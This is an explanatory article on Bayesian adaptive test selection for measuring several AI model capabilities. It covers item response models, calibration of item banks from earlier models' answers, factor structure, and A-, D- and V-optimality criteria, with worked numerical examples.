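# Greedy adaptive test selection for measuring several AI capabilities, and when a fixed test set does better

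## Estimating several capabilities with a limited number of test items

Adaptive testing measures ability by choosing each new question based on the answers so far. Psychologists developed it for people, and researchers now use it on AI models, where a complete evaluation can be slow and expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that its developers repeatedly test on a 519-question benchmark, with each run taking about three hours. The alternative to an adaptive test is a fixed one, a smaller set of questions that the evaluator chooses beforehand and gives to every model. Which one measures better with the same number of questions depends on the question pool and on how the adaptive test chooses from it.

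Suppose an evaluator can run only 40 items and wants separate estimates of a model's reasoning, coding and factual recall. An item is one question or task with a scored result, usually right or wrong, and the items come from a pool of perhaps 500, called an item bank. If the evaluator uses about 13 items per capability and reports three percentages, each has a standard error of √(0.25/13), or about 14 percentage points, when the true success rate is one half. A real gap of ten points between two models would be hard to detect. The percentages also depend on the difficulty of the items chosen, since 60% on hard coding items may be a better performance than 80% on easy ones. Scoring each capability separately also leaves out useful information, because models good at reasoning tend to be good at coding. An item response model corrects for difficulty and uses the correlations between capabilities,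 and careful choice of items can reduce the remaining error.

### The item response model

An item response model is a formula for the probability that a given AI model answers a given item correctly. The version for a single ability, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fit to language models, is

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

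The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the AI model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. On an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model at θ = 0 succeeds with probability 0.12 and a model at θ = 2 with probability 0.88, so a single answer helps to distinguish them. With a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and the answer is much weaker evidence. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had wrong labels.

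For several abilities, θ becomes a list of numbers, the capability vector. The discrimination becomes a list as well, with one loading for each capability, and the formula is

P(correct) = logistic(a·θ − b).

The product a·θ multiplies each capability by the item's loading on it and adds up the results. She and Lin use this form. The difficulty b is now the value this weighted sum must reach for an even chance of a correct answer, rather than a point on the ability scale.

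Suppose a model has θ = (0.5, 1.0, −0.3) for reasoning, coding and recall, in units where 0 is the average of earlier models and 1 is one standard deviation above it. An algorithm puzzle has loadings of 1.2 on reasoning, 0.4 on coding and 0 on recall, with b = 0.3. Then a·θ = 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0, and subtracting b gives a probability of a correct answer of logistic(0.7), or about 0.67. A model with average reasoning and a coding ability of 2.5 would have the same chance, because the formula adds the weighted abilities together and so lets strength in one capability make up for weakness in another. This assumption is questionable for tasks that fail unless every step succeeds.

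Multiple-choice items need a further term, since a model that knows nothing about the subject still gets some of them right. Segall (1996), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, uses c + (1 − c) times the logistic term, where c is the success rate from guessing. With four options and c = 0.25, the probability of 0.67 in the example rises to 0.75. Segall also makes the usual assumption of local independence, which means that for a given θ, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. The probability of a series of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities.

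Loadings and difficulties come from calibration, that is, from the answers of models tested earlier. For now they can count as known.

### From answers to estimates

Results from earlier models give the evaluator some idea of a new model's θ before it answers any items. The prior expresses this idea as a probability distribution over θ. Segall used a multivariate normal distribution, which needs only an average for each capability and a covariance matrix, which records how much each capability varies and how strongly each pair varies together. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) estimate both from the language models in their calibration data. Once the new model has answered some items, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. It multiplies the prior density at every θ by the probability that a model with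 that θ would have given those answers, then rescales the result so that the total is 1.

A small example shows the effect of correlation. Each capability has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and coding has a correlation of 0.8 with reasoning and 0.4 with recall. The evaluator gives one item with b = 0, which loads 1.5 on coding and 0 on everything else, and the model answers correctly.

| | Coding | Reasoning | Factual recall |
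|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with coding | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Estimate after the answer (before: 0) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Variance after the answer (before: 1) | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.955 |

The estimate of reasoning rises even though the item does not depend on reasoning. When an item loads on a single capability, the estimate of any other capability whose correlation with the first is ρ moves ρ times as far, and its variance falls by ρ² times as much. Weak correlations therefore help very little. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance for recall falls by 16% of the amount that the variance for coding does.

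Posterior error is the expected squared error of the final estimates, summed over the capabilities:

posterior error = E[(θ̂₁ − θ₁)² + (θ̂₂ − θ₂)² + (θ̂₃ − θ₃)²],

where θ̂ is the estimate and θ the truth. The estimate that minimises it is the mean of the posterior, and with that estimate the expected squared error of each capability equals its posterior variance. In the example the sum falls from 3 to 2.49. Without any correlations it would have fallen only to 2.72. A wrong answer would have moved the estimates just as far in the other direction and left the same variances, because this item sits at the centre of the prior. Most items do not, and their two possible answers leave different variances. An evaluator who is still planning the test therefore has to average over the answers, weighting each by its probability.

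Sometimes only some of the abilities in the vector matter. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) use a bank of 57 items for assessing cognitive impairment. The answers depend on one general ability and five narrower ones, but they mainly want to estimate the general one. The item response model has to include the narrower ones, which are nuisance abilities, because they affect the answers, but they can have a weight of zero in the error.

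Segall measured how much it helps to use the correlations between subjects, in a simulation of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the American military's entrance test, with nine subjects and 1,145 items. Adaptive tests that treated each subject separately used 120 items in total. An adaptive test of all nine together reached about the same reliability, or better, with 80. Reliability is the squared correlation between true and estimated ability. In another condition, Segall kept the answers from the separate 120-item tests and rescored them with the correlated prior. Reliability for paragraph comprehension, which had ten items and correlations of 0.8 or more with four other subjects, rose from 0.856 to 0.939. Selecting 120 items jointly as well raised it to 0.948. So a large part of the gain came from the scoring, and a fixed test can be scored the same way.

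Segall's simulation conditions were favourable, with examinees drawn from the same distribution that served as the prior and estimated item properties treated as exact. The advantage also disappears when the capabilities are uncorrelated and every item loads on only one of them, since the joint test then amounts to several separate ones. In Wang and Chen's simulations, reported in *Implementation and measurement efficiency of multidimensional computerized adaptive testing*, the gain grew with the number of abilities and the correlation between them.

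### Four ways to choose the forty items

Holding the scoring constant makes it easier to compare ways of choosing items. Here, every procedure uses the same item response model and prior and takes the posterior mean as its estimate, so only the choice of the 40 items differs.

A fixed test set is chosen in full before the first answer. The simplest kind is a random set, which the evaluator draws from the bank, perhaps with a quota for each subject. For an optimised set, the evaluator chooses the items jointly to minimise the expected posterior error. Finding the true optimum is usually infeasible, since a bank of 500 items contains about 10⁵⁹ different sets of 40, so in practice people approximate it. One method in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the ability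 estimates across a group of training models. This kind of construction is usually called "greedy" too, but Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, distinguish it from greedy adaptive selection because it uses no results from the test in progress.

Greedy adaptive selection uses the answers so far to choose the next item. After each answer, the evaluator updates the posterior, calculates for each unused item the expected posterior error after one more answer, and gives the item with the lowest value. Many practical versions use a related quantity instead of posterior error. The calculation covers only the next answer and leaves out how that answer might affect the usefulness of later items.

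The best adaptive policy takes the later items into account. A policy is a complete plan that names the next item for every series of answers that could occur. Written out for a test of three items, it is a tree with seven entries: one first item, two second items depending on the first answer, and four third items. For 40 items the tree has 2⁴⁰ − 1 entries, about 1.1 trillion. The best adaptive policy is the tree with the smallest expected posterior error, and in principle one can find it by working backwards from the end of the test. Let V₀ be the posterior error with no items left to give, which is just the sum of the posterior variances. With r items left,

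Vᵣ(posterior) = the minimum, over unused items, of E[Vᵣ₋₁(posterior after the answer)].

Greedy selection replaces Vᵣ₋₁ in this equation with V₀, which greatly reduces the computation. Li and colleagues give a formula for the number of posteriors that can arise in an adaptive test with right-or-wrong answers. For 40 items from a bank of 500, that number is more than 10⁷¹.

A fixed test set is also a policy. All the branches at a given level of its tree carry the same item, so the answers make no difference. It follows that the best adaptive policy cannot have a larger expected posterior error than any fixed test set, because it is the minimum over a collection that contains all the fixed sets. If adapting were useless, the best tree would simply be one that ignores the answers. Huan and Marzouk make the point by treating batch design, the experimenters' term for a fixed set, as the full optimisation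 problem with an extra constraint. The optimised test set, for its part, can do no worse than the average random one, which gives

best adaptive policy ≤ optimised test set ≤ random test set, on average.

This guarantee holds only on average over the AI models that the prior describes. For one particular model, the best policy may well produce a worse estimate than a fixed test. The guarantee also requires the item response model and the prior to be right, because the policy is calculated from their probabilities, which real answers may not follow.

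The argument also doesn't establish whether greedy selection does better than a fixed test. It implies only that the greedy procedure, as one of the trees in the collection, cannot do better than the best policy. Greedy selection minimises the one-step error at each of the forty items in turn, rather than the error at the end. For some item banks, the result is worse than a fixed set even when the item response model is exactly right. An optimised test set plans all forty items together but gets no feedback. Huan and Marzouk call both approaches suboptimal in general, and which is closer to optimal depends on the item bank.

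### How the methods reached language models

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty, as measured by Shannon's entropy. Entropy is larger the more spread out a probability distribution is. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Much later work on adaptive choice, in testing and elsewhere, starts from this measure. Ranking experiments by entropy usually gives the same order as ranking them by posterior error, but not always. For example, two independent normal estimates with variances of 0.1 and 1.0 have less entropy than two with variances of 0.5 each, because entropy depends on the product of the variances, but their total squared error is larger, 1.1 against 1.0.

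Adaptive tests for people developed separately, largely through the work of Frederic Lord at the Educational Testing Service. *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing* (Lord, 1968) compared simple rules for selecting items based on earlier answers and for scoring the result. *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing* (Lord, 1969) examined procedures that try to match the difficulty of the next item to the ability inferred so far. *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability* (Lord, 1975) reported simulations in which a 25-item tailored test was at least as good as a comparable conventional test of 50 items. In the same year, Owen proposed a Bayesian method of item selection that replaced the true posterior with a normal approximation to keep the computation manageable. Faster computers have since made this approximation unnecessary, as van der Linden points out in *Bayesian item-selection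 criteria for adaptive testing*.

Nearly all operational adaptive tests measured one ability at a time. Segall quotes a 1990 work by Wainer and colleagues, who grant that a test could measure two or more at once but find it "not yet clear exactly why anyone would want to do that". Others had already worked out how to estimate several abilities from an adaptive test. In 1996, Segall added a way to use the prior correlations between abilities when choosing items, and evidence that this could shorten a test by a third.

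Studies of language models disagree on whether to estimate one ability or several. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated a separate one-ability model for each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models, and got worse results when they tried models with several abilities. Krumdick and colleagues, with 65 language models and 163 tasks, found that a general ability plus three further ones predicted performance on unseen tasks better than a single ability did. The breadth of the material may explain the disagreement, since the choice of item response model mattered much less in Krumdick and colleagues' data when they predicted new items from tasks already sampled. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimate far more abilities, with 35 in mathematics alone, for 41 models.

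Researchers cannot observe θ directly, so in experiments on real AI systems they compare their estimates with something they can observe. She and Lin use the pass rate on the complete benchmark, and Krumdick and colleagues use the success rate on held-out items. Researchers can calculate posterior error from the item response model, or measure it in a simulation where they have set θ themselves.

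## Calibrating the item bank and setting the prior over capabilities

The evaluator uses the answers of earlier models to calibrate the item bank and set the prior. After collecting these answers in a table and deciding how many capabilities to estimate, the evaluator fits the item response model, sets the prior, and tests the result on models left out of the fit.

### Collecting the answers

The table has a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues built such a table, the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD). They ran 65 language models from 26 organisations on 109,564 items, drawn from 27 benchmarks and divided into 163 tasks such as organic chemistry, word sorting and US history. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-4.1. They left out reasoning models because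 these cost more to run and have extra settings to choose. Every model answered every item in the same evaluation software, for a total of about 7.1 million answers.

Other tables have more models but less variety. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, covers more than 4,000 models, but many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that near-duplicates make estimates look more precise than they are and bias them towards the largest families. WILD has a milder form of this problem, since 17 of its 65 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen series.

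The evaluator then drops any item that all models got right or all got wrong, because it shows no differences between them. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) dropped 85 of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by subject experts, because all 29 models failed them. Such items might be very useful for testing a stronger model later, but the evaluator can't tell from the table how hard they are. Gaps in the table also need care. In Sharma and colleagues' data, content filters and failed requests caused many of the gaps, often in particular subjects, so counting them as wrong answers could have created false differences between subjects.

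### How many capabilities the data support

Factor analysis is the usual way to choose the number of capabilities. It models the correlations between scores with a few unobserved quantities, called factors, and separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis. They generate random tables the same size as the table of scores, and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the factor of the same rank does in nearly all the random tables. On WILD, the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance and up to three factors passed this test, so Krumdick and colleagues used three dimensions. They specify that these are a general ability and two others, though their formula can be read as a general ability plus three others.

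Another way to choose the number of dimensions is to test which number best predicts the answers of new language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models with one to four dimensions to the answers of 134 language models on 5,055 safety-test items. They calculated how probable each version made the complete sets of answers from language models left out of the fit. The log-likelihood rose by 14,718 with the second dimension, by 6,794 with the third and by only 2,286 with the fourth. BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, was best at two dimensions. They consider two dimensions well established and the third a modest addition.

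Most studies of capability benchmarks find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the eight subject labels of Humanity's Last Exam correspond to separate abilities. The labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers, below the 4.2% threshold for evidence of separate abilities. In simulated data with only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance. The simulations also showed that 29 models were enough to reveal clearly distinct abilities, though not small differences.

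In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared giving each AI model a single ability with giving it a separate one for each of 22 datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. On held-out answers, AUC was 0.83 with one ability and 0.87 with 22. Truong and colleagues conclude that one ability explains performance well. But they found that much of the predictive power came from question difficulty, which both versions include, so a gain of 0.04 from the abilities alone may matter.

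A dominant factor can also reflect which models are in the table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and rose with model size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Capabilities would therefore probably correlate less among models of similar size than in a table that mixes small and large ones. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size helps to determine the capabilities, and it produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. But Kearns found nearly the same split without size in the model after converting the percentage scores to a logistic scale, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the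 shift from one factor to three.

Safety tests seem harder to summarize with a single factor. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between the first two was 0.01, so a model's strictness gives almost no information about its truthfulness. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated at about −0.7 with two benchmarks that reward refusals. In a single safety score, these opposing results would partly cancel out. Safety evaluations therefore need at least two dimensions, though a second may add little when measuring general capability.

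### Free dimensions, named dimensions and the bifactor model

After choosing the number of dimensions, the evaluator has to decide which items may load on which dimensions. One option is to let every item load on every dimension and estimate the pattern from the data. This needs no assumptions about subjects, but it requires many loadings per item. The opposite option is to assign each dimension to a named subject, so that a coding item loads only on coding and the subjects are linked only through their correlations. Each item then has one loading, but the subject labels have to be correct.

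The bifactor model is a compromise. Each item loads on a general ability g and on one specific ability s, usually that of its subject or benchmark:

P(correct) = logistic(a_g·g + a_s·s − b).

The general and specific abilities are uncorrelated, so all correlation between subjects comes from g. Suppose every ability has a variance of 1, and coding and reasoning items all have a_g = 1.2 and a_s = 0.6. In each subject, 1.2g + 0.6s has a variance of 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. The 1.44 comes from g, which both subjects share, so their correlation is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8.

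The coding-specific ability s measures how much better a model is at coding than its general ability g would suggest, not how good it is at coding overall. A very capable model with s = 0 can still code better than a weak model that specialises in code. An evaluator who wants to measure overall coding ability should estimate 1.2g + 0.6s and calculate the posterior error of that sum.

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks. They used RMSEA, which measures how far a structure's predicted correlations are from the observed ones, and AUC, calculated on answers left out of the fit.

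| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted new answers badly, a sign of overfitting. The structure with uncorrelated abilities predicted well but missed the links between benchmarks, which are needed in a short test to estimate one capability from answers that measure another. Hardy and colleagues chose the ordinary bifactor model, which did well on both measures.

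Krumdick and colleagues changed the bifactor model for WILD by replacing the subject-specific abilities with free ones. With three dimensions in all, their formula is

P(correct) = logistic(α(g + k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ − d)).

Every item depends on g with strength α, and the data determine k₁ and k₂, which measure how much the other two abilities matter relative to g. Each item thus has four numbers to estimate.

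### Rotation, and what a dimension means

Free dimensions have no fixed meaning, because the evaluator can rotate the axes of the capability space without changing any prediction. The algorithm puzzle in the earlier example had loadings of 1.2 on reasoning and 0.4 on coding, and for a model with abilities of 0.5 and 1.0 the weighted sum was 1.0. If the evaluator replaces the two axes with (reasoning + coding)/√2 and (reasoning − coding)/√2, the loadings become 1.13 and 0.57, the abilities become 1.06 and −0.35, and the sum is still 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The same holds for every item and model, so the evaluator cannot tell from the answers whether the "real" dimensions are reasoning and coding, or overall level and a leaning towards one of them.

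Rotating the axes while keeping them perpendicular leaves the total squared error across all dimensions unchanged, but it changes the error on each one. This matters when only some capabilities count towards posterior error, because the evaluator must first decide which direction represents, say, coding ability. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate and can change even the unweighted total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used an oblique rotation, and their refusal and contextual-harm factors correlate at 0.65. Named dimensions and the standard bifactor model avoid the ambiguity by fixing in advance which loadings are zero.

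People usually name a free dimension after the items with the highest loadings on it, and the name can mislead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' truthfulness factor rests on two benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, falls under contextual harm rather than refusal strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs.

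Defining the dimensions by subject doesn't guarantee that they measure those subjects. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a dimension called "mathematics" measures mathematics. Better evidence would be that the estimate predicts success on new mathematics tasks better than the general ability alone does.

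### Estimating item properties from few models

WILD has 7.1 million answers but only 65 per item, and the evaluator must estimate four numbers for each item from those 65. That comes to about 438,000 estimates over the whole bank.

Sixty-five answers to an item, one from each model, are too few to estimate its loadings precisely, even in a simplified case. Suppose the item has average difficulty and a single loading with a true value of 1, and the evaluator knows every model's ability θ exactly. If the abilities follow a standard normal distribution, each answer contributes about 0.144 units of information on the loading, the average of θ² × P(correct) × P(wrong). The standard error is then at best 1/√(65 × 0.144), or 0.33, so the estimate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 700 models. Real calibration is harder because the abilities are also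 uncertain and each item has several loadings.

An item's loading has no finite estimate if every model above a certain ability happens to solve the item and every model below it fails, because the fit keeps improving as the loading grows. Sharma and colleagues estimated a discrimination above 5 for between 14% and 26% of their items, depending on where the fitting algorithm started, and capped those values at 5.

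These errors matter most for the items that a test is likely to use. Selection methods favour items with high estimated loadings, and many of those estimates are high partly by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their language models into two halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated it in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

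The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards typical values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a prior distribution on each item's discrimination and difficulty, and the retained share rose to 68% and 76%. Krumdick and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the loadings, which pushes weak ones to zero. When fitting the model, they also predict each answer a second time from g alone and count the errors of both predictions. This pulls the model towards a single ability unless the data clearly support more.

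Truong and colleagues go further and use the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination and differ only in difficulty. With data from 172 language models, adding more item properties did not improve predictions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used data from up to 192 language models. Their likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, although the equal-discrimination model had the better BIC on seven. The two results are compatible, since items can differ in discrimination even when there are too few language models to estimate the differences well. However, assuming equal discrimination makes item selection harder, because the Rasch model cannot distinguish informative from uninformative items of equal difficulty.

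Truong and colleagues also developed amortised calibration, which predicts a question's difficulty from its text. They convert each question into a list of 4,096 numbers with the language model Llama-3-8B, and fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from those numbers. Answers to one question therefore affect the estimated difficulty of similar questions, and the formula can estimate a new question's difficulty before any model has answered it. Across the 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question. However, the formula does not predict loadings, which a test of several capabilities also needs.

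Another response is to collect more information from each answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, record the length of a model's reasoning as well as whether its answer was right. On four sets of mathematics problems, more able models tended to write longer reasoning, so length helps to estimate ability. They report that their method needs fewer language models for calibration than an item response model based on correctness alone.

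### Setting the prior and testing it on new models

Once the item properties are fixed, the simplest prior is a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training models' estimated abilities. Krumdick and colleagues use this prior. The covariance is uncertain. With 65 unrelated models, an estimated correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.1, and the standard error is larger if some of the models are related. When an evaluator calibrates each subject separately, errors in the ability estimates also tend to pull correlations towards zero, although this effect is small if each subject has hundreds of items.

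A new model may also be much stronger than those in the table, and then their average is a poor starting point. Information about how the new model was built can help. Truong and colleagues used data on 67 models to predict ability from the logarithm of training compute, and reached an AUC of 0.82 when both the models and the questions were new. An evaluator could use such a prediction as the prior mean and the variance of its errors as the prior variance. The correlations between capabilities should then also be estimated from these errors, since Kearns's results suggest that the correlations are weaker once model size is taken into account.

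The final check should leave out whole models. If the evaluator hides only some of a model's answers, its other answers have already influenced the estimated item properties, so the check is easier than testing a new model. Krumdick and colleagues fitted their item response model on 55 of the 65 models, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random splits. A stricter check would leave out a whole model family at a time, so that the training data contains no models closely related to the test models.

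The evaluator should also look for pairs of items whose answers still correlate after accounting for the estimated capabilities. Such pairs violate local independence, so the posterior counts overlapping evidence twice and becomes too narrow. Hardy and colleagues found such pairs under all six of their structures.

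## Choosing the next item

With a calibrated item bank and a prior, the evaluator can begin testing a new model. In greedy adaptive selection, the evaluator scores every unused item, gives the model the best one, updates the posterior, and repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, write this loop in a form that works with any measure of uncertainty. For an item marked right or wrong, the score is

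expected uncertainty = P(right) × uncertainty after a right answer + P(wrong) × uncertainty after a wrong answer,

and the item with the lowest value comes next. The measure of uncertainty is the selection criterion. If it is the sum of the posterior variances, the loop minimises posterior error one step ahead. Other criteria suit other purposes or are easier to calculate.

### How much one answer narrows the estimate

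Many criteria start from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much an item's answer narrows the estimate in each direction of the capability space. For an item with loadings a and a probability p of a right answer at the current estimate, it is

information matrix = p(1 − p) aaᵀ.

Here aaᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the loading on capability i times the loading on capability j. The algorithm puzzle from the first section has loadings of 1.2 on reasoning and 0.4 on coding, and p = 0.67. Its matrix has 0.32 for reasoning, 0.04 for coding and 0.11 in each of the two entries that link them.

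The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9, so an item the model will almost certainly solve contributes little. Guessing lowers the factor further. *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection* (Mulder and van der Linden, 2009) uses a formula for multiple-choice items that gives a four-option item at the model's level a factor of 0.15 instead of 0.25.

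A single answer gives information only about the weighted sum a·θ. A right answer to the puzzle is evidence of good reasoning or good coding, but it can't separate the two. To separate them, the evaluator needs items whose loadings are in different proportions, or a prior.

Under local independence, the matrices of different items add up. Segall's Bayesian version also adds the inverse of the prior covariance matrix. If Σ is the current covariance matrix and w stands for p(1 − p), the covariance after one more answer is approximately

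Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + w aaᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ − w (Σa)(Σa)ᵀ / (1 + w aᵀΣa).

This formula treats the posterior as a normal distribution. The list Σa contains the covariance of each capability with the weighted sum a·θ, and aᵀΣa is the variance of that sum. The variance of each capability therefore falls by

w × (its covariance with a·θ)² / (1 + w × variance of a·θ).

An item helps most when the evaluator is still unsure about a·θ and when a·θ is strongly correlated with the capabilities of interest. Krumdick and colleagues use the second form of the update after every answer because it avoids inverting a matrix.

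### Criteria based on the covariance matrix

The best-known criteria come from the theory of experimental design, which labels them with letters. Each one reduces Σ_new to a single number.

**A-optimality** minimises the trace of Σ_new, which is the sum of the variances. Under the normal approximation this sum is the posterior error, so A-optimality suits an evaluator who wants every capability estimated accurately. If some capabilities matter more, the evaluator can weight the variances. The units also matter, because doubling the scale of one capability quadruples its variance and its influence on the choice.

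**D-optimality** minimises log det Σ_new, the logarithm of the determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the region in which the capability vector probably lies. For a normal distribution, entropy equals half of log det Σ plus a constant, so D-optimality also gives the largest fall in entropy, which is

½ log(1 + w aᵀΣa).

Items therefore rank by w aᵀΣa alone. Changing the units or rotating the axes, even obliquely, does not alter this ranking, so D-optimality is convenient for free dimensions, whose axes are arbitrary. But as with any entropy measure, one very precise estimate can offset a poor one.

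**V-optimality** minimises the variance of predictions for a chosen set of target items:

sum over target items t of a_tᵀ Σ_new a_t.

This selection rule suits an evaluator who cares more about success on particular benchmarks than about the capabilities themselves. It worked best in Krumdick and colleagues' preliminary experiments. Their formula measures the variance of each item's predicted log-odds, a_t·θ − b_t, rather than of its predicted probability. An item that the model is almost certain to solve can therefore count as much as one whose outcome is uncertain, even though uncertainty about θ hardly affects the predicted probability of solving the easier item.

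To measure only one combination of abilities, λ·θ, the evaluator can use **c-optimality**, which minimises λᵀΣ_newλ. In the earlier bifactor example, λ would be (1.2, 0.6) for overall coding ability.

When some abilities are nuisance abilities, Mulder and van der Linden propose **A_s-optimality** and **D_s-optimality**, which use the sum of variances and the determinant, respectively, for the wanted abilities only. The evaluator first computes the full Σ_new and then removes the rows and columns of the nuisance abilities. Uncertainty about a nuisance ability still counts to the extent that it makes the wanted estimates less certain.

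Because of this, an item that measures only the nuisance ability is sometimes the best choice. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure reasoning, reading is a nuisance, and the two have uncorrelated priors with variances of 1. After 16 items that each load 1 on both abilities and have p = 0.5, both variances are 0.56 and the covariance is −0.44. The evaluator now knows the sum of the two abilities fairly well but cannot tell whether the model reasons well and reads badly or the reverse. A pure reading item with a loading of 1.5 and p = 0.5 would lower the variance of reasoning by 0.085. A pure reasoning item with the same loading but p = 0.9 would lower it by only 0.056.

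Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, use a compromise between ignoring and fully counting the nuisance abilities:

sum of wanted variances + δ × sum of nuisance variances, with δ between 0 and 1.

At δ = 1 this criterion is ordinary A-optimality, and as δ approaches 0 it becomes A_s-optimality. They also prove results about its behaviour in long tests, which the next section covers.

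Choosing the item with the largest total information, the trace of its information matrix, minimises the variance for a single ability without a prior. Krumdick and colleagues point out that this does not hold for several abilities, because the variances depend on the whole matrix. If the items with the highest loadings all measure reasoning, the trace rule can keep choosing them long after reasoning is well estimated.

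### One step by hand

Suppose the capabilities are reasoning and coding, each with a prior variance of 1, and with a prior correlation of 0.6. Three items are available. Item A loads only on reasoning, item B loads only on coding and is fairly easy for this model, and item C loads on both.

For item C, Σa = (1 + 0.6, 0.6 + 1) = (1.6, 1.6), and the variance of the weighted sum is aᵀΣa = 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2. With p = 0.5, w is 0.25. Each variance falls by 0.25 × 1.6² / (1 + 0.25 × 3.2) = 0.64/1.8 = 0.356, so their sum falls by 0.711. Entropy falls by ½ log 1.8 = 0.294 nats (using the natural logarithm). The same calculation for A and B gives the other columns.

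| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings (reasoning, coding) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| p at the prior mean | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance of a·θ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Fall in summed variance, normal approximation | 0.490 | 0.360 | 0.711 |
| Fall in entropy, normal approximation | 0.223 | 0.154 | 0.294 |
| Expected fall in summed variance, full calculation | 0.382 | 0.324 | 0.534 |
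| Expected fall in entropy, full calculation | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.205 |

Both criteria choose C, and the covariance matrix changes from

[1, 0.6; 0.6, 1] to [0.644, 0.244; 0.244, 0.644].

The answer to C lowers the correlation between the capabilities from 0.6 to 0.38. That answer mostly gives information about what they have in common, so the remaining uncertainty is more specific to each.

C is the best choice here because the capabilities are correlated in the prior. If they were uncorrelated, A would lower the summed variance by 0.360 and C by only 0.333. The trace rule would choose A even with the correlation, because p is the same for both items and 1.5² is larger than 1² + 1². If coding were a nuisance and only the variance of reasoning counted, A would be slightly better, lowering that variance by 0.360 compared with 0.356 for C. If only coding counted, C would still be best.

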